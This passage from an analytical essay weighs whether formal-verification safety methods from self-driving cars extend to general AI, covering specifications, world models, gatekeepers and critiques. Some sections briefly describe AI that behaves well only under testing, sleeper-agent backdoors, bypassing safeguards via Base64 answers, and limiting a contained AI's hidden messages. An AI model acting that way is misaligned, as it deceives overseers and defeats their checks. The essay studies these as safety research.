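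While the car drives, monitors check that the assumptions about its operational design domain still hold. If an assumption is about to fail, a backup takes over, with its own smaller specification and a world model that makes weaker assumptions. For example, the main system might have to drive legally and comfortably to a destination in light traffic and moderate rain, whereas the backup might only have to stop without hitting anything, in any weather. There can be several levels of backup. This is the simplex architecture with a separate specification for each controller.

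This is the most convincing of the eight examples because most of these parts already exist for cars in some form. But it lists neural networks for perception without explaining how a proof would cover a missed pedestrian. Like the other seven, it describes a problem, a specification, a world model and an AI system, but doesn't name a verifier, the component that is supposed to produce the guarantee.

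### Code translation and medical diagnosis

In another example, a language model translates software from C, an old programming language prone to memory errors, into Rust, a newer one designed to prevent them. The specification requires the new program to behave the same way as the old one and to be free of certain classes of security flaws. The world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

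The framework fits better here than it does for cars, because the old program already defines correct behaviour and the world model is small and easy to check. For instance, a function that averages two numbers by adding them and halving the result goes wrong if the sum is too large for the computer to store. A proof can exclude such numbers, and the program can test for them exactly each time, whereas a car can only estimate the grip of a wet road. If the proof fails, the owner can keep using the old program. However, a faithful translation also copies any mistakes in the old program's logic.

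In the medical diagnosis example, by contrast, the specification and world model are placeholders. The specification requires the system to "precisely diagnose diseases based on the presenting symptoms", explain their causes and recommend effective treatment. This restates the task in ordinary language, and a verifier couldn't use it without a definition of a correct diagnosis for each set of symptoms. Doctors often disagree about the correct diagnosis, and the same symptoms can have several causes. The world model is a model of the human body and of environmental factors that contribute to disease, but no one has a model of the body that predicts how a particular patient will respond to a particular drug. The example also doesn't include a backup, although referring the patient to a doctor would be an obvious one.

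Engineers could write a narrower specification, for example that the system must never recommend a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, or a dose above the legal maximum. A gatekeeper could enforce this by checking the patient's record. This would prevent some serious mistakes, but the system could still recommend a harmless dose of the wrong drug while the real disease got worse.

In the interview, Ammann and Goldhaber accepted that a poor model gives a weak guarantee. Goldhaber said that a world model built from the biology he remembers from school would support hardly any guarantee. Ammann described a screening system so uncertain about toxicity that it blocks every new chemical, which would make it safe but useless. They expect world models to improve as scientific knowledge does, with AI helping to build them. That hope is reasonable, but the medical example is still a research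 goal, while parts of the driving example describe existing engineering.

### The verifier scale

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by how much safety they would provide:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, which makes systems comparable |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random |
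| 4 | Chooses new inputs according to how the system responded to earlier ones |
| 5 | Does the same, but also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | Samples so that it would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines the search of level 5 with the eventual coverage of level 6 |
| 8 | Does the same, and can also state at any time how much it has not covered |
| 9 | Gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is sure to be correct, or proves that the probability is zero |
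| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Falsification mostly belongs at level 4, because it builds new scenarios from earlier near misses. If it also uses the internal states of the car's neural network, it reaches level 5. The scale measures what people can conclude when a search finds nothing, so falsification does not get a higher level just for being good at finding failures.

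Dalrymple and colleagues require level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A level 7 search would eventually cover every possibility, but if it runs for a week without finding a failure, nobody knows whether it has covered most of them or almost none. A level 8 search also gives the proportion covered. If it has covered all but 0.1 per cent of the situations the system will meet, weighted by how common they are, and has found no failure, the system fails in at most one situation in a thousand. The GS AI definition is a little more lenient, because it also accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit.

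Level 10 is not necessary for formal proofs. People don't have to understand a proof if they understand the program that checks it.

The RSS proof is at level 9, and the following-distance argument is probably short enough for level 10. But this scale rates only the verifier, so the proof stays at level 9 even on a wet road where its braking assumption is false. The framework therefore has separate scales for specifications and world models, and a system needs a good score on all three.

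### Why testing is not enough

Much of the case for GS AI is that nothing else could give enough assurance. Testing can't, partly because serious failures may be rare. If one request in ten million causes a disaster, a million random tests will miss it about 90 per cent of the time, yet a system handling a hundred million requests a day would cause about ten disasters daily. Testers can look for likely weak points instead of choosing prompts at random, but they can still try only a finite number. Dalrymple adds that users connect a released model to other software and call it repeatedly in ways no tester tried.

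Adversaries make matters worse because they look for the inputs that testers missed. They may also have planted the weakness themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research on models with a hidden backdoor whose trigger can't be found without breaking a cryptographic code. Testing such a model for longer would make almost no difference.

A system might also behave well only while people are testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software to cheat, but an AI system could learn to do something similar in training. Moon and Varshney cite experiments with "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when given a certain signal. The models kept doing so after standard safety training. Even a system that doesn't cheat may face conditions that its testers never saw, because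 widespread use of powerful AI would change the world.

A gatekeeper holds up fairly well against these objections. It checks the outputs that will take effect, so the system has no separate test to recognise. A prompt may change what the agent tries to do, but it can't make a false statement provable. The proof covers rare cases as well as common ones, as long as the world model includes them.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that safety without a proof is impossible against a capable enough opponent. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement has a proof if it is true in every model of the axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, they reason that if no proof exists that a computer system is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a superintelligent attacker may find it.

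This is right about a precisely described machine, but it doesn't establish everything Tegmark and Omohundro need. The theorem guarantees that a safe machine has a proof of its safety, but not that anyone can find the proof or that it is short enough to write down. A memory of just 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so checking them one by one is infeasible. A system without a known proof may therefore still be safe. The argument also covers only a mathematical description of the machine, whereas an attacker can heat the physical chip or bribe an operator. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this problem and want hardware that provably detects tampering and runs only programs that carry proofs, though they acknowledge that some of the necessary components don't exist yet.

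### Stating the assumptions

Critics can object that the world is too complex for a proof about a model to establish much about reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model just puts them in writing. For example, a company that tests its AI system for six months before releasing it assumes that users will behave roughly as the testers did.

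Formal verification requires writing assumptions down, which is an advantage over testing, even though testing seems to assume less. In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), for example, the hardest braking to expect from the car in front is a number in a formula. A regulator can dispute that number, and researchers can measure how often real drivers exceed it. A neural network trained on recorded traffic also depends on how hard other cars braked, but nobody can look up the value it relies on. Monitors can check whether a written assumption holds while the system runs, and the public can help decide what risk to accept.

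The reply does not show that the assumptions are true, and they must be very accurate for long tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues show that, in a simple case where the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, a car that makes ten decisions a second and needs five seconds to stop takes 50 steps, and the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.5 per cent. For an agent's task of 5,000 steps, that figure drops to 61 per cent. As one remedy, they suggest approving a system only for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but it reduces the total error only if someone corrects the world model in between.

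They also argue that accurate models must be possible if AI is dangerous at all, because an AI system could take control from people only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires good predictions. But an attacker needs to predict only the consequences of one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to account for every plan that might work. And even if an AI system has an accurate model, that model may be inside its neural network, where people can't read or check it.

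### Feasible or only desirable

The argument from necessity shows that a guarantee would be valuable and that testing can't provide one. But the argument would be just as sound if nobody could ever build a world model of human society, so advocates of GS AI need other evidence that it is feasible.

Part of the case for extending driving methods to general AI comes from older branches of engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. But bridge engineers could use laws of mechanics that hold for every bridge, and there is no comparable theory of how people react to advice from a machine.

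Better evidence comes from AI that writes proofs. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro still lacked AI that could verify large programs by itself, but they expected it soon. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark presented a small demonstration in which a neural network learned to add binary numbers, another program automatically extracted the network's method as ordinary code, and the researchers proved the code correct for all numbers. Since then, progress has been faster than even the advocates expected. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple cancelled plans to fund specialised AI for this work because he expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes coding agents that write proofs about software and revise them until a proof checker accepts them. The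 objection that so many proofs would be too expensive was reasonable in 2024 but is much weaker now.

Better proof methods still leave open the question of what to prove. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 revision of Dalrymple's plan, writes that as verification grows, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for LLM agents. On one benchmark, language models translated instructions into a formal planning language, and only 25 to 34 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. A gatekeeper would enforce the wrong translations as strictly as the right ones. The travel contract has a similar gap. No formula defines a good hotel, so both sides agree to treat a particular AI model's rating as the truth. The proof guarantees a rating of at least 7, but the family may still dislike the hotel.

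Guarantees may also make agents much less useful. In another study that Dantas and colleagues review, safeguards blocked 94 per cent of the unsafe actions of agents that handle transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A gatekeeper with a complete specification would block those routes too, but the agents would still have to find safe ways to do the work.

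Most advocates make more modest claims than the phrase "guaranteed safe" suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues present GS AI as part of a portfolio that includes testing, and value partial successes such as a computer that provably can't be logged into without the right credentials. Ammann said in the interview that the framework isn't suited to producing a verifiably safe chatbot, though Goldhaber preferred to say "not yet". He hopes to start in areas that are easy to model, such as software and power grids, and expand from there.

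Tegmark draws a stricter conclusion, proposing in his talk that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as companies may not sell a drug without figures on its side effects. The proposal would apply even if nobody could produce such bounds, in which case it would amount to a ban on AGI.

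## The case that they do not extend

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson replied to the advocates of guaranteed safe AI in an essay that uses self-driving cars as its main example. These cars rely heavily on machine learning, people's lives depend on them, and companies have spent large sums on making them safe. A proof that a car will not crash would be worth a great deal to any of these companies, yet no car comes with one. Dickson infers that such proofs are beyond current engineering, and that proofs about more general AI systems are even further off. RSS doesn't contradict him, because its proofs cover only at-fault collisions under stated assumptions.

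Dickson's other example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran a tool called PropCheck on the design of the onboard computing system that guided the landing. The tool explores every state the design can reach, and it showed that the design had no bugs for any permitted input. The check did not cover the descent, or the possibility that a transistor might fail on the way down. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis in which programming errors account for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

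Dickson slightly overstates the case when he writes that no formal guarantees exist for any engineered system in the physical world. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues formally verified parts of ACAS X, a system now in service that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. But their proof assumes that the aircraft follow the advice and have no mechanical faults, so it too is about a simplified model.

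### Five limitations

Dickson draws five conclusions about what to expect in the near term:

1. Proofs will cover at best a rough approximation of how an AI system behaves in the physical world, over short periods.
2. They will not cover threats that are hard to model, which include most or all of the worst ones.
3. For most threats, nobody will have the detailed data about the current state of the world that a precise model needs.
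4. AI will give major help with this work only once it is superintelligent, if at all.
5. Proofs about deployed machines will require intensive, continuous inspection of those machines.

Dickson's main illustration of the modelling problem is a machine that builds DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson argues that the only precise way to prove a new virus harmless is to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, and they chose an unusually simple cell to make this feasible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also scarce. When a Google team mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, the map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that level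 of detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

Omohundro replied, in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that he and Tegmark had no such simulation in mind. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that nobody can make the machine build anything else. The critics had some grounds for their reading, since Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of software that would refuse any design not "provably safe for humans". But the list is a much better proposal, because it replaces a question about biology with a comparison between two strings of letters, which a short program can do exactly. A researcher with a new and useful sequence would, however, have to wait for the board.

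Another of Dickson's examples is a proof that a chatbot's answer will not misinform anyone, for which no such list is possible. The recipient might post the answer online or use it in a political speech, and even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context. Ammann concedes this case, as she did in the interview. She has a better answer on missing data, which is that a model needs less of it if it only sets limits. The following-distance formula, for instance, requires a figure for how hard the driver in front can brake, but no data about that driver's brain.

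Dickson expected AI to help with writing proofs but not with building models. He reasoned that artificial general intelligence would only match human experts, who have already spent millions of hours on the relevant sciences, and doubted that even a very large number of extra experts would change much. His view seems too pessimistic about work that needs only thought. Ten thousand copies of an expert-level system, running day and night, would work ten million hours in six weeks. But some of the missing knowledge has to come from experiments, and the copies couldn't speed up a clinical trial.

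The prediction that proofs would come first was right. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to bring formal verification, for decades a fringe pursuit, into mainstream software engineering. World models have developed more slowly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models with formal guarantees as a research goal but describes them as still challenging to construct. Ammann wants AI to assist human modellers without replacing them, because a misaligned system could plant errors in the model. That is sensible, but it means progress depends on how fast people can check the work.

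### Guarantees with probabilities

Dickson also wrote that most advocates hope to prove failure rates of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe rightly objected that this misdescribes Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition of GS AI also allows limits on the probability of harm. Dickson's description better fits Tegmark, who in his talk *Provably Safe AI* wanted the laws of physics to make certain harms impossible.

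Dickson replied that a probabilistic guarantee is of little use against the worst threats, because a single failure could be a catastrophe and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt to make a DNA machine produce a pathogen has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries 500 times has a 99.3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, the attacker's overall chance falls to 0.05 per cent, so a probabilistic guarantee can be worth having if the limit is low enough. But real attackers learn from their failures, and a limit that holds on average over ordinary use doesn't hold for inputs chosen to cause harm. Most dangers to a car are closer to chance, so a low crash probability is more meaningful for cars.

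He also suspected that a guarantee with 50 per cent confidence would take almost as much modelling as one with close to 100 per cent. This is plausible for a virus in a human body but less so for a car, where engineers can get a useful estimate from the measured failure rates of sensors and brakes.

### Whether the proof belongs to the machine

Anyone can check a mathematical proof without trusting its author, and advocates consider this a main benefit of their approach. Dickson doubts that this benefit extends to machines. The buyer of a DNA machine could confirm every line of its safety proof and still not know whether the proof describes the machine they received, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Chatbot users are worse off because they reach the system over the internet and can't inspect anything. Dickson expects a credible guarantee to require access to the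 hardware, source code and designs, which AI companies are unlikely to grant and which would create security risks.

Ammann answers that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system. In the usual arrangement, a chip holds a secret key, calculates a fingerprint of the software it is running, and signs the fingerprint with the key. An outsider can then compare the signed fingerprint with the one in the proof certificate. Ammann acknowledges that this works only if nobody has tampered with the chip.

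A genuine chip may also behave differently from the model in the proof. Omohundro himself gives an example in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), a list of proposals he wrote with Goldhaber. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads certain rows of a memory chip until bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof about the software alone would not cover this. The containment proof by Moon and Varshney, which holds for an abstract model of the agent framework and not for the Python program that runs, does not cover it either.

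So Ammann's solution is plausible, but engineers have yet to build it at the necessary scale. In her 2026 revision of Dalrymple's plan, she acknowledges that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question, and that adapting existing techniques to provide it "requires further work". The problem is milder for cars, because a regulator can buy a car and take it apart, but can't do this with a model on a company's servers unless the company cooperates.

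### Weights, world models and tools

Zac Hatfield-Dodds is a more sympathetic critic. He maintained Hypothesis, a Python testing tool that about a million developers use. He attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, and turned down an offer to be a co-author. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said he likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio of safety methods, but rejected three common reasons for relying on it.

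Proving things about a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is difficult because even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof that ignores rounding would establish nothing about the real model.

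Omohundro disputed this at first, pointing out that a proof doesn't have to predict the exact output if it can show that the output stays within a safe range. But simple methods for calculating such ranges don't account for how quantities are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, a simple method puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. One commenter expected that, over the billions of operations in a large language model, the range would grow until it excluded nothing. More careful methods track these relations, but tracking all of them takes exponentially more time.

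Omohundro then accepted that this might not be a fruitful approach to large models and turned to the gatekeeper, which checks a model's outputs and ignores its weights. Ammann also largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds about weights but considers the point not centrally relevant to GS AI. The advocates are right about this, and driving supports them, because RSS works without anyone verifying the planner. But the objection still applies wherever the gatekeeper relies on a neural network for information about the world, as it does in a car.

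Hatfield-Dodds also criticizes the combination of world model, specification and verifier. He said that with these "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. But moving a problem can make it easier. RSS, for example, replaces a question about a neural network with questions about braking and response times. Nobody has found a comparable set of measurable questions about how people will respond to a general-purpose AI system.

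Finally, he likes the idea of having AI write verified software tools, but doubts that these tools could replace general AI, as some have proposed. Hand-written or verified programs are unlikely to match machine learning at what it does best, so people would keep using general AI for those tasks, and its risks would remain. Tools are also easy to turn into agents, because a user can repeatedly ask a tool which action would be best and have the answer carried out automatically.

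Omohundro replied that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a powerful AI system could accept only formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs. He agrees that others will build agents anyway, and takes this as a reason to secure the world's infrastructure against them. That is a reasonable answer on agents, but it leaves open how much useful work people can state formally. One commenter asked Ammann to estimate what share of economically valuable work would qualify. On current evidence, the share is small for LLM agents, since Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable, captured the intended meaning, and kept the agent useful.

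### Which objections also count against driving

Several of these objections apply to cars as much as to general AI. Any proof about a car is a proof about a model of the car. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) makes the general point that proofs of software correctness give assurance that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. Some of the people most afraid of superintelligence agree. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* (If Anyone Builds It) rejects the demand for a proof as probably impossible to meet, even in principle, because we might be wrong about how the world works.

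This rules out an unconditional guarantee, but it doesn't make verification worthless, or the following-distance proof would be worthless too. The distinction mattered in David Manheim's *Proveably Safe Self-Driving Cars* (2024), which offered driving as a counterexample to the sceptics and proposed combining RSS with a verified operating-system core and measured failure rates for the sensors. Manheim originally wrote that cars following the rules would only have accidents if their sensors were wrong. After a critic pointed to slippery roads and pedestrians, and called RSS a proof about a toy world, he changed "have" to "cause" and added further conditions.

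The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich objected that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because this would require a system to recognise everything it doesn't know. For example, a car's cameras may pick up a new kind of scooter or a kangaroo. He suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim added the phrase to his title. The phrase describes what RSS achieves well, and it isn't specific to cars.

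Another commenter on Manheim's essay predicted that a gatekeeper for a car would either block so much that the car could hardly drive or allow actions that nobody had proved safe. The simulations of pulling over and turning at an intersection count against this, at least for the scenarios they covered. A similar prediction about LLM agents is harder to dismiss. Users have bypassed a model's safeguards by getting it to answer in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, so a checker that assesses a text's meaning would have to decode every encoding the model can use.

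Verification must also account for harm to other people's systems, a problem that driving largely avoids. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a remote database server and happens to trigger an unknown bug. Engineers can specify what their own program does, but to prove that it never harms another system, they would need to know that system's flaws. The task is simpler for a car because one rule, keeping a safe distance, protects every other vehicle regardless of its software.

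Recent impossibility theorems add less to this case than their titles suggest. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws on Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will behave safely. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any sound verifier fails to certify some acceptable cases once they are complex enough. But a gatekeeper doesn't have to decide every case, since it can refuse any action that comes without a proof of safety. The theorems therefore imply that it will block some safe actions, but not that it will allow unsafe ones. Blocking safe actions could seriously limit a system that has to do many kinds of work, whereas a car can usually slow down when an action is refused.

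### Closed domains and powerful AI

Hatfield-Dodds responded to Ammann's defence by criticising the argument as a whole. He wrote that when advocates discuss feasibility, they describe their approach as "suited for well-understood closed domains", which exclude natural language, but when they discuss importance, they insist on rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI. He acknowledged that these claims often come from different people.

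In her essay, Ammann considers GS AI a good fit for electrical grids and supply chains, but a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do. Yet she wants it to contain AI systems that might manipulate human psychology, copy themselves out of their developers' control, or carry out research to improve themselves.

One of her two ways of connecting these claims is to restrict what a dangerous system can communicate. If the gatekeeper demands a proof that a solution is the only correct one, the system can either give that solution or decline. Its choice conveys at most one bit of information, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. If the specification allows 1,000 equally good solutions, the choice can convey about ten bits. The method is ingenious and doesn't require a model of human psychology, but most useful tasks, such as writing a program or a report, have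 an enormous number of acceptable solutions.

The other reply is that verification could protect society instead of controlling the AI system. Verified software and hardware would leave a rogue system, or a criminal using one, with fewer weaknesses to exploit, and many narrow applications could together provide broad protection. This is the better reply, because computer security is a relatively closed domain and also matters for the risks from powerful AI. Better security would make a dangerous model harder to steal, for example. But this reply gives up the original claim, because a verified power grid may withstand an attack by an AI system while the system remains free to deceive its users or do harm elsewhere.

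The replies therefore answer only part of the complaint, because they show that proofs in closed domains can reduce the danger from general AI, but not that anyone can guarantee how general AI itself will behave. ARIA's programme has also shifted towards reducing the danger. It originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In the 2026 revision, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

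Hatfield-Dodds also called GS AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, and Hatfield-Dodds had already bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that no such lock would exist by the end of 2026. To win, Goldhaber needs a formally verified design and at least three working copies by then, and the locks must survive attempts by expert lockpickers during the following year. A lock is about as closed a domain as physical engineering offers, with a few metal parts and no neural network. Goldhaber later put his chances below 10 per cent because no relevant project had started. If nobody tries, Hatfield-Dodds will win the bet, but this won't show whether such a lock is possible.

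## The case that they extend only to bounded interfaces

Some researchers accept the objection about closed domains but expect the methods from driving to carry over wherever a general AI system can affect the world only through a channel that engineers understand, such as a setting on a power grid or a request to a payment service. They expect this to hold however general or opaque the system is. They expect no guarantee where the channel is ordinary conversation. Nora Ammann comes close to this view when she explains what guaranteed safe AI is good for, but the reasoning is older and comes from work on cars.

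### Specifying the whole system

Seshia and colleagues advised engineers to specify the whole car because specifying its object detector might be impossible. They also allowed engineers to specify an intermediate part of the system, one that contains the learned component and that they can still describe precisely. Engineers can then use the requirements on that part to work out what the component must do.

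Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking must never hit a stationary object in its lane. It travels at 20 m/s, takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s², so it covers 10 m before braking and another 50 m while braking. The detector must therefore report any stationary object in the lane from at least 60 m away. Because the requirement covers every such object, the car stops even if the network misclassifies a standing pedestrian as a signpost. This removes much of the recognition problem, but the network still has to distinguish solid objects from shadows and drifting plastic bags, or the car will brake unnecessarily.

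The same approach works for some uses of a language model. A company can require that an agent pay out no more than 5,000 euros a day and pay only suppliers on a list. Neither rule requires defining what it means to read an invoice correctly. With a chatbot, there is no larger system to specify, because the model's text is the system's entire output. Seshia and colleagues thought that a formal specification might be impossible for any task that involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and a chatbot's task is close to that.

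A channel's input also has to be narrow. Formal verification first succeeded with device drivers and with the protocols that keep a processor's memory caches consistent. In both cases the surroundings can affect the system only through a well-defined interface, so engineers could assume that the surroundings might do anything the interface permits. Seshia and colleagues expected that in city traffic this approach would produce so many false alarms that the results would be useless. A car has a narrow output but a very wide input, and RSS handles the input by assuming that other drivers behave reasonably. The payment rules need no such assumption because they depend only on amounts and account numbers, so in this respect a payments agent is easier to verify than a car.

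### Where Ammann draws the line

Ammann considers Guaranteed Safe AI suited to power grids, supply chains and verified software, but not to chatbots. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, she explains that it works best in domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics do not dominate. She thinks natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

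People affect a power grid too, but she expects the approach to work where their actions average out. If each of 10,000 households has a 5 per cent chance of boiling a kettle at a given moment, independently of the others, about 500 kettles will be on, and the number will almost never exceed 600. Nobody has to predict what any one household will do. An AI system might control a large battery on the same local cable, where its only output is how much power the battery draws. If the cable can carry 10 MW and the households never need more than 6 MW, a checker that caps the battery at 4 MW protects the cable, however the AI system chooses the amount.

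The figure for the households doesn't hold if many people act at the same time, as when a whole town gets up at half-time in a cup final. It also wouldn't hold if one AI system advised thousands of households to charge their cars at the same hour, when electricity is cheap. The battery's channel would still be narrow, but the AI system would also have a channel through the residents, which the model left out.

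Ammann's answer to Dickson about viruses shows how much a well-chosen interface can simplify verification. Dickson thought that only a simulation of a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, could prove a new virus harmless. Ammann would look only at the surface of human cells. She would pair each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the cell membrane, and model whether the two together could let the virus in. Each model covers a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair can let the virus in, it can't infect anyone. This replaces the whole-body simulation with a long list of small problems, although each is still hard. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. The guarantee would cover only entry into human cells, so a virus that destroys wheat would pass.

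She also limits how capable the AI system may be. GS AI is for systems that could seriously help someone cause large-scale harm but could not discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This upper limit matters for any argument from interfaces because engineers can close only the channels they know about, and a system that discovered new physics might find another.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

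ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has moved in the same direction. Dalrymple first planned for the programme to build mathematical tools, develop AI that could use them, and apply the results in industry. ARIA's funding page describes an £18 million award to a single non-profit organisation for developing the AI. Up to five teams received money to spend three and a half months on full proposals.

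ARIA never made the award. In November 2025 Dalrymple told ARIA that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He had come to think it more likely than not that no team would win. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop the selection at once, and they stopped it.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in physical industries, which were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of releasing powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's page on Dalrymple's programme, progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Demonstrating a safer way to release such models is much less useful once companies already sell them through chat services.

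The earlier call for applications named energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA's page features one of the funded projects, SAILS, which is about pharmaceutical supply chains. The SAILS team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how drugs move through it. ARIA's accounts of the programme do not mention a self-driving project, even though a self-driving car was one of the eight examples in the 2024 framework. The closest match is in Ammann's 2026 revision of Dalrymple's plan, which lists cars' electronic control units among many possible applications.

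The revised plan, from May 2026, moves the £18 million to the tools and puts cybersecurity first. For a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send messages over the internet that they used to send over dedicated wires, and a firewall controls which ones get through. Few components have a more clearly bounded interface. ARIA now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each result.

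This is some evidence for the narrower view, but it is weaker than it looks because the reasons Ammann and Dalrymple gave were about timing and politics. They wanted results sooner, and feedback comes faster in information technology than in physical industries. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. They did not report that anyone had tried to verify a broader system and failed, and the revised plan still aims to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

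### What a verified kernel used to cost

Ammann and Dalrymple both cite HACMS, a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA, as proof that verified software can withstand attack. HACMS relied on the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that must run with full control of the machine.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports how much work it took to verify the seL4 microkernel. Designing and writing the microkernel's roughly 10,000 lines of code took two person-years. Proving that the code does what its specification requires took another 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof. The team spent nine more person-years improving the proof tools. Most companies never considered such a proof because it takes so much work.

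People with the necessary skills were also rare. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. The researchers advise against verifying existing programs, because writing a program and its proof together is easier. They also advise engineers to verify only the parts of a system that protect the rest.

HACMS tested this on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots. At the start, professional attackers had six weeks with the quadcopter's documentation and source code. They learned to cut off its operator mid-flight and fly it themselves. The researchers then rewrote much of its software and proved, among other things, that it would discard any message without valid credentials. After 16 months, the attackers had another six weeks with all the source code and couldn't break in remotely.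 The test excluded physical access, and the researchers assumed that the hardware was correct.

### Proofs written by AI

According to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, verified software stayed rare mainly because people had to write the proofs by hand. That was no longer necessary in 2026, when AI agents wrote a proof for xv6, a small operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*). The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of code, compared with 48 for seL4. The project took 102 days, including the development of a new proof framework. That would be little more than half a person-year even if both researchers had worked on nothing else.

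The two kernels aren't fully comparable. Industry uses seL4, and its proofs show that one program can't read another's secrets. The xv6 proof doesn't yet cover this, but it goes down to the individual steps by which a processor carries out an instruction. xv6 wasn't designed to be verified, so the project also succeeded despite going against Fisher's advice about existing programs. The agents found 11 bugs in the process.

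Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports similar savings for security software. AI agents wrote both the programs and the proofs, with only general directions from a human supervisor. For FrodoKEM, a program that exchanges encryption keys and is designed to resist quantum computers, the agents needed about six hours of supervision. A junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. Philipp estimates that the agents reduced human time by a factor of 20 to 40, where the lower figure includes time spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions. He calls this single comparison only illustrative, but it agrees with the experience at MIT.

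Results in mathematics suggest that the length and difficulty of a proof will soon matter little. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) concerns a problem about the limits of quantum computers that had been open for well over a decade. The company's AI system completed a proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture, but believed it because Lean had certified it and other experts had worked through it.

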